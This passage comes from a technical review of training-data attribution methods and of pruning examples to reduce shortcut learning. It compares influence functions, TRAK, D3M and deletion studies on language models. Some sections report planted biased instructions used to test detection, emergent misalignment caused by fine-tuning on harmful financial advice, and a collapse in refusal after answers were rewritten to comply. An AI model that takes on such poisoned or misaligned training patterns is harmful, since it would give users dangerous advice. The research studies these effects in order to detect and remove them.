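A lower learning rate makes the estimates more accurate, but it also produces a different and possibly worse model. Deng and colleagues derived a measure that predicts, without retraining, how wrong an example's estimate is likely to be. It correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the size of the actual errors. A pruning experiment could use it to keep examples with unreliable estimates in the training set.

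### Stability across training runs

A small change in the order of the training data can alter an example's influence score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST twice, changing only the order of the first two examples of one class. One of these examples scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later.

Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all had low overlap between the sets of influential examples they identified across several seeds. Overlap is the number of examples two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For instance, two sets of 100 that share 50 examples have an overlap of 50/150, or 0.33.

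Some of this variation may be real, in that an example may have mattered more in one training run than in another. Sindlinger and colleagues credit Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) with finding that leave-one-out effects themselves vary with the randomness of training. An example's effect in one particular run is of little use for pruning, because the pruned model comes from a new run. Pruning needs an estimate of how the example affects training in general.

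Even averaging over many runs may not settle which example to remove. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1%. Removing the other raises it by 1%, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but someone who plans to retrain once should probably delete the first, while someone who plans to train many models and keep the best should delete the second.

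The f-INE method scores a training example by how easy it would be to tell from the training run whether the example was included. At each pass over the data, it compares the test example's gradient with the gradients of two batches, one with the training example and one without it. This gives two sets of numbers, one for each kind of batch. The score, μ, is the distance between two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, that would be as hard to tell apart as the two sets. At μ = 0, the curves are identical. At μ = 2, a cut-off halfway between them would put 16% of each curve on the wrong side.

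To test f-INE, Panda and colleagues added 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion to a set of instructions for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Across three training runs, the scores from f-INE varied 64% less, relative to their average size, than those from LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. The top fifth of the f-INE ranking contained more than 60% of the biased Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS and 20% expected from a random ranking. In a search for mislabelled MNIST images, however, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn.

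A score can easily be stable without being accurate. Scoring each example by its word count, for instance, would give the same result in every run. f-INE's better recall of biased examples is therefore stronger evidence for it than its lower variation. Moreover, that variation was estimated from only three runs.

### Adding up scores over a group

For models with a convex loss, which has a single valley, influence functions remain accurate even for fairly large groups. Basu and colleagues cite Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, for this result. Accuracy here can mean the right order without the right size. The model with one weight from the previous section, trained on 95 aligned and 5 conflicting images, shows the difference:

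| Aligned images deleted | Predicted fall in loss on a conflicting image | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 2.30 |

The sum of the scores is always too small, and the error grows with the size of the group. But the scores rank the three deletions correctly, so the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects is 1. An experimenter could use the scores to choose the most helpful deletion, but not to predict how much it would help.

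The usual group test for neural networks is the linear datamodelling score, which Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK. To calculate it, researchers:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's output on a test example.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the recorded outputs, and average it over many test examples.

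Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on about 233,000 passages from Wikipedia articles. They measured how long it took to score all of these passages against 487 test passages.

| Method | Linear datamodelling score | Storage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.26 | 575 GiB | 241 seconds |
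| Gradient similarity without curvature | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

Leaving out the curvature removed nearly all the predictive value. Storing the gradients in less detail also reduced accuracy, and LoGRA's score fell from 0.31 to 0.14 when it had a sixteenth of the storage. Two experiments described as using influence functions may therefore rely on rankings of very different quality.

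A good linear datamodelling score is also weaker evidence for shortcut pruning than it seems, because it is measured on random subsets, which barely change the mix of examples. About 5% of the Waterbirds training images are bias-conflicting, and in 95% of random halves the share would be between 4.4% and 5.6%. Pruning is meant to change the share much more than that, and nobody has tested influence estimates on that kind of data set.

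Repetition causes another difficulty. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter language model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned them only from the documents that stated them. For each fact stated in N documents, the researchers checked what share of those documents were among the N highest-scoring ones.

As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test question brought TRAK's share close to zero. In a second task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. BM25, a keyword search that ranks documents by the words they have in common with the query, did well throughout.

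Each of the 50 documents about a fact should have a low leave-one-out score, because the other 49 can replace it. But documents about unrelated facts should score even lower, so repetition alone does not explain the poor ranking. Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging over the whole document, because only a few words state the fact and the rest add noise.

Two remedies improved simple gradient similarity in a test with 50 documents per fact and the irrelevant documents included. The share of correct documents was 0.01 at first. Counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in each document raised it to 0.30, using the negative log-odds loss described in the previous section raised it to 0.35, and combining the two raised it to 1.00. This was a favourable case, since an invented name occupies only a few tokens. A background that fills most of a photograph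 has no comparably small part to select.

### Do the highest-scoring examples have the relevant property?

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this on ordinary text, and checked by retraining that the model had learned each property from the examples they were looking for. They used four grammatical properties: the use of reflexives such as "himself", the use of negative polarity items (words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation), the choice of quantifier after "there are" (as in "There are few cars"), and the word order of questions such as "Which girls ran?" They also used a set of facts, each linking two names, such as Warsaw and Poland.

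For each grammatical property, the procedure was as follows:

1. Find the training sentences that have the property, by searching for particular words or for patterns in the grammar.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another, from the same initial weights, on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Test both models on pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. Keep the pairs that the full model gets right and the other model gets wrong.
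4. For each pair that remains, score a sample of 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one.
5. Count how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences have the property.

The models used the GPT-2 design, with 125 million parameters for the smaller training sets and 356 million for the largest. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage accuracy after training on the full corpus, then after training without the sentences that have the property. Guessing would score 50%.

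| Training tokens | Reflexives | Negative polarity items | "There" with quantifiers | Question word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 58.1 → 61.7 | 34.0 → 18.0 | 91.7 → 68.5 | 21.8 → 12.6 |
| 130 million | 59.6 → 56.9 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 22.0 → 19.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 74.7 → 30.5 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 39.3 → 27.8 |
| 5.6 billion | 75.0 → 49.9 | 86.0 → 54.0 | 98.1 → 91.3 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

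With the largest training set, removing the sentences lowered accuracy on all four properties by 7 to 32 points, so the models had learned at least part of each property from those sentences. The smallest drop was for "there" with quantifiers. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for that property missed about a fifth of the relevant sentences, so the model trained after filtering could still learn from some of them.

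The influence test used the pairs that only the full model got right. The next table gives the results for the largest training set. It also lists how many pairs only the filtered model got right, because these show how often answers changed for some other reason. The last three columns give the percentage of the top ten sentences that had the property.

| Property | Only the full model right | Only the filtered model right | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
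|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 69 | 1 | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 1 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
| Question word order | 191 | 49 | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Reflexives | 354 | 103 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

K-FAC did best on all four properties. For facts, TrackStar did best and K-FAC came close, but the best result was only 35% for a model trained on the same corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These figures are far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus, but most of the top ten still did not mention both names.

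The poor result for reflexives may be partly due to a flaw in the test. On 103 pairs, the model that had never seen the relevant sentences did better than the one that had. If chance moved a similar number of pairs in the opposite direction, more than a quarter of the 354 test pairs did not depend on those sentences. The test of facts has the same problem. In the model trained on Wikipedia, filtering turned 261 correct answers wrong but corrected 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with a single seed, so they could not separate chance changes from real ones.

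Model size had little effect on how well influence scores found the other three properties, but for reflexives the scores were much better in models trained on less text. With 68 million tokens, however, the retraining check failed for reflexives, with 276 pairs favouring the full model and 312 favouring the filtered one. There is therefore no good evidence that those 276 answers depended on the removed sentences, and the better scores do not show that influence functions work better on small models.

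On reflexives, all of BM25's top ten sentences were correct, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself", which a keyword search can match directly. BM25 matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on everything else. On facts, the subtraction put it at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 searched for "France" and ignored "Paris". It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

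If a shortcut is a known word, such as "never" in MultiNLI, a keyword search is a simpler way to find the examples that contain it. Influence scores are more useful when the shortcut is unknown or has no fixed wording.

Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For a test sentence about a boy who hurt himself, a training sentence about a boy who hurt his knee could help the model choose the right pronoun. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten in the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. But 22% were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

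The choice of query also mattered. For reflexives and negative polarity items, the correct sentence alone was a poor query, and subtracting the score for the incorrect sentence made a large difference. For facts and the other two properties, subtracting it changed little. Someone pruning Waterbirds can't know in advance which case applies, so the matched land and water images suggested in the previous section would be the safer query.

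### What a weak correlation means for pruning

A correlation of 0.40, as in LoRIF's leave-one-out test, is too low to judge a single example. If the estimated and true effects both follow bell curves, the estimates put two randomly chosen training examples in the right order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same estimates can still identify a group of examples that is useful to delete. The 10% of examples with the highest estimated harm have an average true harm 0.73 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.75 for a perfect ranking and zero for random deletion. About 22% of the deleted examples would be less harmful than average, and some might be helpful. The deletion works because the errors partly cancel over a large group.

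Sindlinger and colleagues found something similar when they compared three ways of calculating K-FAC scores. Among sentences that had the property, one version's scores correlated with those of the other two at only 0.20 to 0.75, depending on the property. Yet the share of correct sentences in that version's top ten was never more than 6 percentage points below the best version's share. The comparison used only 16 test pairs per property, but it suggests that two rankings can disagree about individual sentences and still be almost equally good at finding the right kind.

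Errors cancel only if they are unrelated. If a method ranks very short texts too high, as K-FAC did with the place names and dates, deleting its top-ranked examples removes many short texts, and a larger deletion makes the distortion worse. Averaging over seeds does not help, because the bias is the same in every run. Before retraining, an experimenter can compare the chosen examples with a random set of the same size for differences in length, label and source. A large difference unrelated to the suspected shortcut is a reason to change the score before deleting anything.

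## Does deleting the examples rated harmful reduce shortcut use?

Deleting the examples rated harmful can reduce shortcut use. The best evidence comes from *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method called Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M). The method estimates how much each training example hurts accuracy on the groups that a model handles worst, deletes the examples that do harm on balance, and retrains the model. Worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 44 points on four data sets.

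### How D3M chooses what to delete

D3M rests on datamodels rather than the classical influence formula. The output that they predict here is log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct label. Because a datamodel simply adds up one coefficient for each training example, the average prediction over a group of test images is also a sum, and so is any weighted average over groups. Worst-group performance then becomes a simple function of which examples are in the training set:

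1. Train an ordinary model and measure its average loss on each group in a validation set with group labels.
2. For each training example, average its coefficients over the validation images in each group.
3. Give each group a weight proportional to exp(loss), so that the groups with the highest loss count most. The weighted sum of the averages is the example's group alignment score.
4. Delete every training example with a negative score and retrain.

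The next table works through the score of an invented training image, a landbird on land.

| Validation group | Loss | Weight | Coefficient | Weight × coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.135 | +0.05 | +0.0068 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 0.150 | −0.01 | −0.0015 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.3 | 0.165 | +0.01 | +0.0017 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 0.549 | −0.04 | −0.0220 |

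The total is −0.015, so D3M deletes the image. With equal weights the average would be +0.0025 and the image would stay.

Jain and colleagues estimated the datamodel coefficients with TRAK, using the gradients of 100 networks trained on the full training set, instead of retraining on thousands of subsets. This still requires 100 training runs before the first deletion. Their formula multiplies each coefficient by one minus the model's probability for the correct label of the validation image, so validation images the model gets wrong count for more within each group.

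Deleting every image with a score below zero is risky in principle. In the one-weight model, it would remove all 95 aligned images and reverse the shortcut. Real images also teach the core feature, which can keep an aligned image's score above zero. On the one data set where Jain and colleagues varied the number of deletions, this rule deleted only slightly more images than was best.

### What D3M gained

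D3M needs group labels for the validation set but not for the much larger training set. Auto-D3M, a variant, needs no group labels. The table compares D3M's worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with that of ordinary training and of two ways of balancing the groups.

| Method | Group labels used | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
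| Balancing by deletion | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Balancing by resampling | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Auto-D3M | None | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |

CelebA-Age is the task of telling young faces from old ones. The training set has about 40,000 bias-aligned images, of young women and old men, and 10,000 conflicting ones. Balancing it by deletion discards 30,000 images and keeps 20,000. D3M discarded about 10,000 and kept 40,000. (Jain and colleagues also write that D3M removed 2.4 times fewer images than balancing, which would be about 12,500.)

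If all 10,000 deleted images were aligned, the share of aligned images fell only from 80% to 75%. By the log-odds account, this would reduce the shortcut's weight from 1.4 to 1.1, while balancing would reduce it to zero. Yet D3M did 7 points better than balancing by deletion. Some of that lead probably comes from D3M keeping twice as much data, since balancing by resampling, which does not shrink the training set, also reached 75.6%. But D3M matched resampling with three aligned images left for every conflicting one, so the images it removed must have done much more harm than average.

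A comparison with random removal supports this conclusion. On CelebA-Age, Jain and colleagues compared deleting increasing numbers of images by D3M score with deleting them at random, either from the whole training set or from the aligned groups. D3M raised worst-group accuracy more efficiently than either kind of random deletion. They ran this comparison and reported deletion counts only for CelebA-Age, so the gains on the other three data sets could come more from changes in the mix of groups.

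On MultiNLI, neither form of balancing helped much, but D3M gained almost 9 points, roughly matching the 75.9% that Mulchandani and Kim reached with group labels for the training data. Balancing by deletion also lowered the average of the six groups' accuracies from 80.9% to 73.6%, while it was 81.5% after D3M.

Jain and colleagues looked for patterns in the images that D3M rated most harmful on CelebA-Age. The worst-rated subgroups included young people with grey hair and old people with sideburns, bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow. The core features in these images are plausibly hard to learn, because grey hair, for example, suggests the wrong age for a young face. Deleting the five worst-rated subgroups raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. D3M reached 75.6% by choosing individual images, so this worked better than choosing whole subgroups.

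Many images in those subgroups had labelling errors. Jain and colleagues give the example of platinum blond hair recorded as grey. That error is in CelebA's hair annotations, not in the age label that the network learned. If many of the age labels were wrong as well, part of the gain came from removing mislabelled images. A control that corrected or removed only the wrong labels would separate that part from the rest.

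Tong and colleagues found that TRAK could reliably identify the most influential examples, but deleting a fifth of the data also removes many less influential ones.

### Finding the groups from the scores

Auto-D3M replaces the group labels with guesses. Each validation image has a list of coefficients, one for each training example, and two images have similar lists if the network's answers on them depend on the same training data. Within each class, Auto-D3M finds the direction in which these lists differ most (their first principal component) and splits the images along it. It treats the end where the model does worse as the underperforming group, then runs D3M with the guessed groups.

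The split puts 35% of each class in the guessed worse group. That suits Waterbirds, where half of the validation images in each class have a conflicting background. In a validation set with the same mix as the training data, only about 5% of images would conflict, so at least six in seven images in that group would be aligned, and the query set would mostly contain cases where the shortcut works. For MultiNLI, Jain and colleagues also chose the component because it separated pairs with negation from pairs without it, which required knowing the shortcut.

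They used the same procedure to look for unknown shortcuts in ImageNet and found several that a person could name, such as tench (a fish) photographed with or without a human, and strawberries on or off a plate. Accuracy on the worse group of strawberries rose from 35.6% to 50.5% with guessed groups and to 51.9% with groups assigned by hand. Overall ImageNet accuracy barely changed, going from 64.0% to between 63.8% and 63.9%. The class-level tests are small, with only 50 test images per class. Deleting every example that scored below zero removed too many here, so they used validation data to choose how many to delete.

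### Treating bias-conflicting examples as if they were mislabelled

*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* instead looks for examples worth keeping, which are the bias-conflicting images. It searches for them the way one would search for mislabeled images, because both contradict what the model has learned from the majority and should therefore have high self-influence.

The score worked poorly on a fully trained model, where many of its top-ranked images were bias-aligned. A bias-conflicting image still has its core feature, so other images of its class help the network classify it, which they don't do for a mislabelled image such as a dog labelled "cat". Suppose most seagulls in the training set appear over the sea and one appears in a desert. Once the network has learned something about seagulls, the other seagull pictures help it classify the one in the desert, so that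 picture's self-influence drops.

The remedy is to compute the score before the network has learned the core feature. The method trains a network for five passes over the data, using a loss that gives extra weight to examples the network already fits well, and then computes self-influence from the last layer. Final accuracy changed little between 3 and 11 passes, but one pass was too few. In longer runs, conflicting images made up a shrinking share of the top-ranked images.

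Even then, one network's ranking contains many errors. The method therefore trains three networks from different starting weights, takes the 100 highest-scoring images per class from each, and keeps only the images on all three lists. One test used a version of CIFAR-10 in which an image defect such as fog or pixelation predicted the class. About 450 of its 45,000 images were conflicting. A single network's list of 1,000 images contained about 249 conflicting ones, while 267 images were on all three lists, about 182 of them conflicting. Taking the overlap removed about 670 aligned images but lost 67 conflicting ones. On Waterbirds, 64% of the final set was conflicting, compared with 5% of the training data.

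The method fine-tunes an already trained model on these images for 100 steps rather than deleting them, with a small weight on a random sample of the rest. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6% without group labels, averaged over three runs. That is close to D3M's 87.2%, though the two methods started from different models. The result is evidence that the score can find conflicting images, but it does not test pruning.

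Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy when there was no shortcut to correct. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the defects did not predict the class, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 73.6%. Selecting 2,000 images per class instead of 100 avoided this drop, but choosing that number requires some idea of how strong the shortcut is.

A network that uses only the background cannot distinguish a waterbird on water mislabeled "landbird" from a real landbird on water. In a data set with many label errors, the selected set would contain both, and the network would learn the errors during fine-tuning.

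### When the scores follow the shortcut

An attribution score is computed from a trained model, so it can inherit the model's shortcut. The workshop paper *Text-Guided Data Attribution* (2025) showed this for scores based on the neural tangent kernel, which, like TRAK, uses a linear approximation of the network.

We can see how this happens in a network's last layer, where an example's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by the features that the earlier layers pass on. Leaving curvature aside, the score between a training image and a test image is how well their errors match multiplied by how similar their features are. When Fazla and Hashemi compared a trained network's representations of Waterbirds images, the closest pairs mostly shared a background, even when the birds were quite different. The same was true of CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text that had not been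 trained on Waterbirds.

Background similarity spoils the ranking for some queries but not others. For a waterbird on land, it makes the landbirds on land look harmful, and those are the images pruning should find. For a waterbird on water, it makes the landbirds on water look harmful, and deleting those would strengthen the shortcut.

The text-guided method deletes a training example only if it has a strongly harmful score and matches a written description of the bias. The description is derived from a small validation set annotated with existing metadata or, if there is none, by a vision-language model. If the description were "waterbirds on water", the landbirds on water would be kept whatever their scores. *An Efficient Subset Selection Strategy Using Text-Guided Data Attribution* (Shubham, Sastry and Ap, 2026) reports that retraining on the remaining data improved both average and worst-group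 accuracy and beat other attribution-based methods. Requiring a match can help only with shortcuts that a person or a vision-language model can put into words.

An older method used the same weakness to detect shortcut use. In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) trained the language model BERT to tell short sentences from long ones. Each sentence began with a marker word that matched its length 90% of the time. They then compared the gradient of one long sentence with those of other long sentences, scoring similarity from −1 to 1. Sentences with the same marker as the first scored 0.15 higher on average than sentences with the other marker. Since the marker isn't what makes a sentence long or short, they took the gap as a sign that the model was relying on the marker.

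Influence tuning trains the model to close that gap by alternating ordinary training steps with steps that reduce the squared difference between the two averages. If sentences with the same marker average 0.60 and the others 0.45, the penalty is 0.15², or 0.0225. In controlled tests, the method did better than adversarial training, which tries to remove the shortcut from the model's internal features. Influence tuning deletes no examples, but it works only when the shortcut's value is known for the training examples it compares.

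### Why wrong labels are easier to catch

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested whether influence scores could find label errors they had planted. They took the handwritten 4s and 9s from MNIST, relabeled a fifth of the 9s as "4", and trained a small network. The query set was every test image that the network misclassified. At a chosen cut-off, the influence scores flagged almost 90% of the changed labels (roughly 1,070 of 1,190) and 0.40% of the others (about 40).

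The separation was much weaker on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, and Jørgensen and colleagues changed a fifth of the positive labels to negative. Images with changed labels still tended to have higher scores. But for one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten training images rated most harmful had a changed label. If 20% of all labels were wrong, ten images drawn at random would include at least three with wrong labels about a third of the time. The true share of wrong labels was lower because only positive labels were changed, so this would happen by chance less often, but a single test image is weak evidence either way. The network was larger than the one for MNIST, and the scores used only its last layer. Neither experiment included deleting the flagged images and retraining, so both measured only detection.

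A correctly labelled shortcut example is harder to catch than a wrong label. A 9 labelled "4" contradicts the core feature, so it tends to raise the loss on any test image that looks like it. A waterbird on water raises the loss only on test images where the background misleads, and lowers it on the rest. If the query set has the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training data, the two effects can cancel.

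Each shortcut example also gives a weaker signal than a mislabeled one, because the model fits a typical aligned image well. In the model with one weight, a wrong label on such an image would make its gradient 19 times as large. The shortcut in Waterbirds also comes from 4,555 aligned images together, whereas a few hundred wrong labels may cause most of the damage from mislabeling.

Checking the result is also harder. A person can see that a flagged digit has the wrong label, but a picture of a duck on a pond has nothing wrong with it, and it also helps the model learn what a duck looks like. Only retraining without the picture can show whether removing it improves the model.

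### Deletion in language-model training

Two studies of language models deleted examples and retrained, and found smaller effects than D3M did, but neither tested a shortcut. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used pairs of short summaries in which people had marked the better one. They cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of such pairs are noisy, since these judgements are often unreliable. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 8,500 pairs to predict the preferred summary, and scored each training pair by its influence on 100 randomly chosen validation pairs.

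Deleting the 10% of examples rated most harmful and retraining from the original model raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points over training on everything. This gain was not statistically significant, and the standard error of a single accuracy on the 1,000 test pairs is also about 1.5 points. Influence pruning did better than deleting a random 10%. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature, was about as good as random deletion at finding harmful pairs. The query set may have limited influence pruning, since randomly chosen validation pairs probably contain the same unreliable judgements as the training data.

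Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether the problem is the choice of examples or deletion itself. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 questions that a model should decline to answer, such as questions with a false premise. They then took 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking and deleted it, doubled its weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the answers. Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, deletion and doubled weight had weak effects, often in the wrong direction, and were not reliably better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the answers had large effects in the intended direction.

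They repeated the test with refusals of dangerous requests. The table shows one model's scores on HarmBench, where higher means safer. The model scored 0.841 without any change to the data.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Examples rated harmful to refusal | Examples rated helpful to refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.863 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
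| Answers rewritten as refusals | 0.838 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Answers rewritten to comply | 0.584 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the examples rated harmful gave a score of 0.825, and so did deleting the examples rated helpful, although the first should have raised the score and the second should have lowered it. The ranking had still identified examples that mattered, because when Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers to comply, the examples rated helpful did far more damage than random ones.

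These results are compatible with D3M's. Luo and colleagues deleted one example in forty from the fine-tuning data of models that had already learned a great deal in pretraining. On CelebA-Age, Jain and colleagues deleted one in five and trained the network from random weights, so the deleted images had accounted for much more of what the network had learned.

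## Which method chooses better when both are tested on the same training data?

No published study appears to have deleted examples by confidence and by influence on the same shortcut benchmark, then retrained and compared the results. The comparison therefore relies on separate studies and related tests. Scores from separate studies can't show which method chooses better, because their baselines differ. Ordinary training on Waterbirds scored 57.9% in the D3M study and 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's study.

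### The closest tests on shortcut data

*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* comes closest to this comparison. It used coloured digits, CIFAR-10 with image defects, Waterbirds and BFFHQ (a set of faces in which most young people are women and most old people are men). It ranked the training examples by loss, gradient size, influence and self-influence, and measured what share of the top-ranked examples were bias-conflicting. For self-influence, the share was mostly below 25%.

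This test measured detection but not the effect of deletion. Because the study assumed no unbiased validation set was available, it computed influence scores with the training set as the query set, which is a poor choice for exposing a shortcut. It therefore left out the most promising kind of influence ranking, which uses bias-conflicting queries and might have done much better.

Fazla and Hashemi did retrain, but compared only scores that do not use influence. Even these gave very different results. Keeping the hardest 10% of Waterbirds by EL2N gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1%. Keeping the hardest 10% by SelfSup, which rates an image by its distance from the nearest cluster of similar images, gave 75.4%, and a random 10% gave 62.2%. The result of comparing one confidence score with one influence score could therefore depend more on which scores are chosen than on the difference between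 the two approaches.

Confidence filtering can work well when the shortcut is easy and common. *LARP* (2025) planted shortcuts in CIFAR-10 and in Adult, a table of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000. In Adult, it set the education value to the maximum for 85% of the high earners, so about 21% of all records carried the shortcut. Deleting the 25% of examples with the lowest loss removed more than 85% of those with a planted shortcut.

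### Deleting fine-tuning data from OLMo-3

The most direct comparison of influence with other ways of choosing examples is *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee, July 2026), an experiment on OLMo-3 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Rosser and Lee took the version that had finished pretraining and "mid-training", a further stage concentrated on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning, and fine-tuned it to act as an assistant.

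To limit the compute needed for each run, they trained only an adapter (a small set of added weights) on 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the model's published fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning: bold and structured formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, liberal-leaning answers, answers favourable to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while redirecting the user. Each behaviour had 100 test questions, and another language model scored the answers.

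Rosser and Lee then scored every training document for each behaviour in four ways:

1. EK-FAC estimated the document's influence on the model's behaviour on a set of queries.
2. A probe, which is a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, rated how strongly the document showed the behaviour. They trained it on synthetic answers that showed the behaviour or its opposite.
3. An activation method measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on questions that elicit the behaviour, and compared the direction of that shift with the shift on the document.
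4. A language-model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read the document and rated it from −5 to 5.

They deleted the top 10% of each ranking and retrained the adapter from the same mid-trained model, then repeated this with the top 25%. As controls, they deleted equal numbers of documents at random.

Targeted deletion clearly reduced only refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best. For the other six behaviours, it generally did no better than random deletion. The probe seemed to reduce the use of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely become an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on every behaviour.

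Most surprisingly, deleting 2,500 documents chosen for the behaviour "your feelings are valid" did not make the model say the phrase less often, although only about 0.2% of the documents, or 50, contained both "valid" and a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee also tested the behaviour of presenting both sides by deleting documents in successive steps, following the judge's ranking. The behaviour declined, but no faster than with random deletion.

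### A control test with harmful financial advice

A deletion could fail just because the rankings were bad. To check this, Rosser and Lee used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad advice makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 documents of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used each method to choose 6,000 documents to delete, and retrained after each deletion. They then collected 800 answers from each model, 100 to each of eight questions.

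| How they chose the 6,000 documents | Finance documents among them | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| True source of each document | 6,000 | 0.0% |

After random deletion, half of the remaining training data was still harmful, yet the misalignment rate fell by almost five points, probably because the model trained on less data. EK-FAC lowered the rate by 1.8 points more than random deletion did, which is about the sampling error on 800 answers.

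EK-FAC also found more of the finance documents than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. An influence score is meant to find the documents with the largest effect, so it should leave less misalignment even if it finds fewer of the finance documents. The table gives only one result per method, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap.

### Why deletion worked in one test and not the other

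In the control test, the misalignment came from one identifiable half of the data, but OLMo-3's broad behaviours had no such source. When Rosser and Lee trained the adapter on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, most of the behaviours still appeared. Bold formatting and validation of feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase.

Refusal therefore seems to depend on particular documents. Rosser and Lee confirmed this when they took the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe had rated highest for refusal and added them to the coding-only data, which restored refusal.

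They offer two explanations for the other behaviours. Nearly every document may contribute a little to these behaviours, or the mid-trained model may already have them as part of an assistant persona that almost any fine-tuning brings out. The mid-training data did include Tulu 3, an instruction collection that also supplied fine-tuning data. For several behaviours, merely starting the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," raised its score to that of the fine-tuned model.

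If mid-training had already taught the behaviours, deletion should work better on a model that skipped that stage. When the test was repeated for two behaviours on such a model, targeted deletion was somewhat more effective, especially for validating feelings. But the model still learned mostly the same behaviours from fine-tuning, so mid-training cannot be the whole explanation.

The amount of data deleted also differed. The control test deleted half the documents, exactly as many as were harmful. With a 10% deletion, even a perfect ranking would have removed only 1,200 finance documents, and 44% of the remaining data would still have been harmful. The control test shows that some of the rankings were informative, but not that deleting 10% or 25% would have been enough. The same problem applies to a common shortcut, because most of its aligned examples would remain after such a deletion.

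### Limits and objections

None of the four methods was a confidence filter. The probe and the judge choose documents by content and need a description of the behaviour, so their success in the control test doesn't show whether deleting easy or hard examples would work. The behaviours were also response styles rather than shortcuts in the strict sense.

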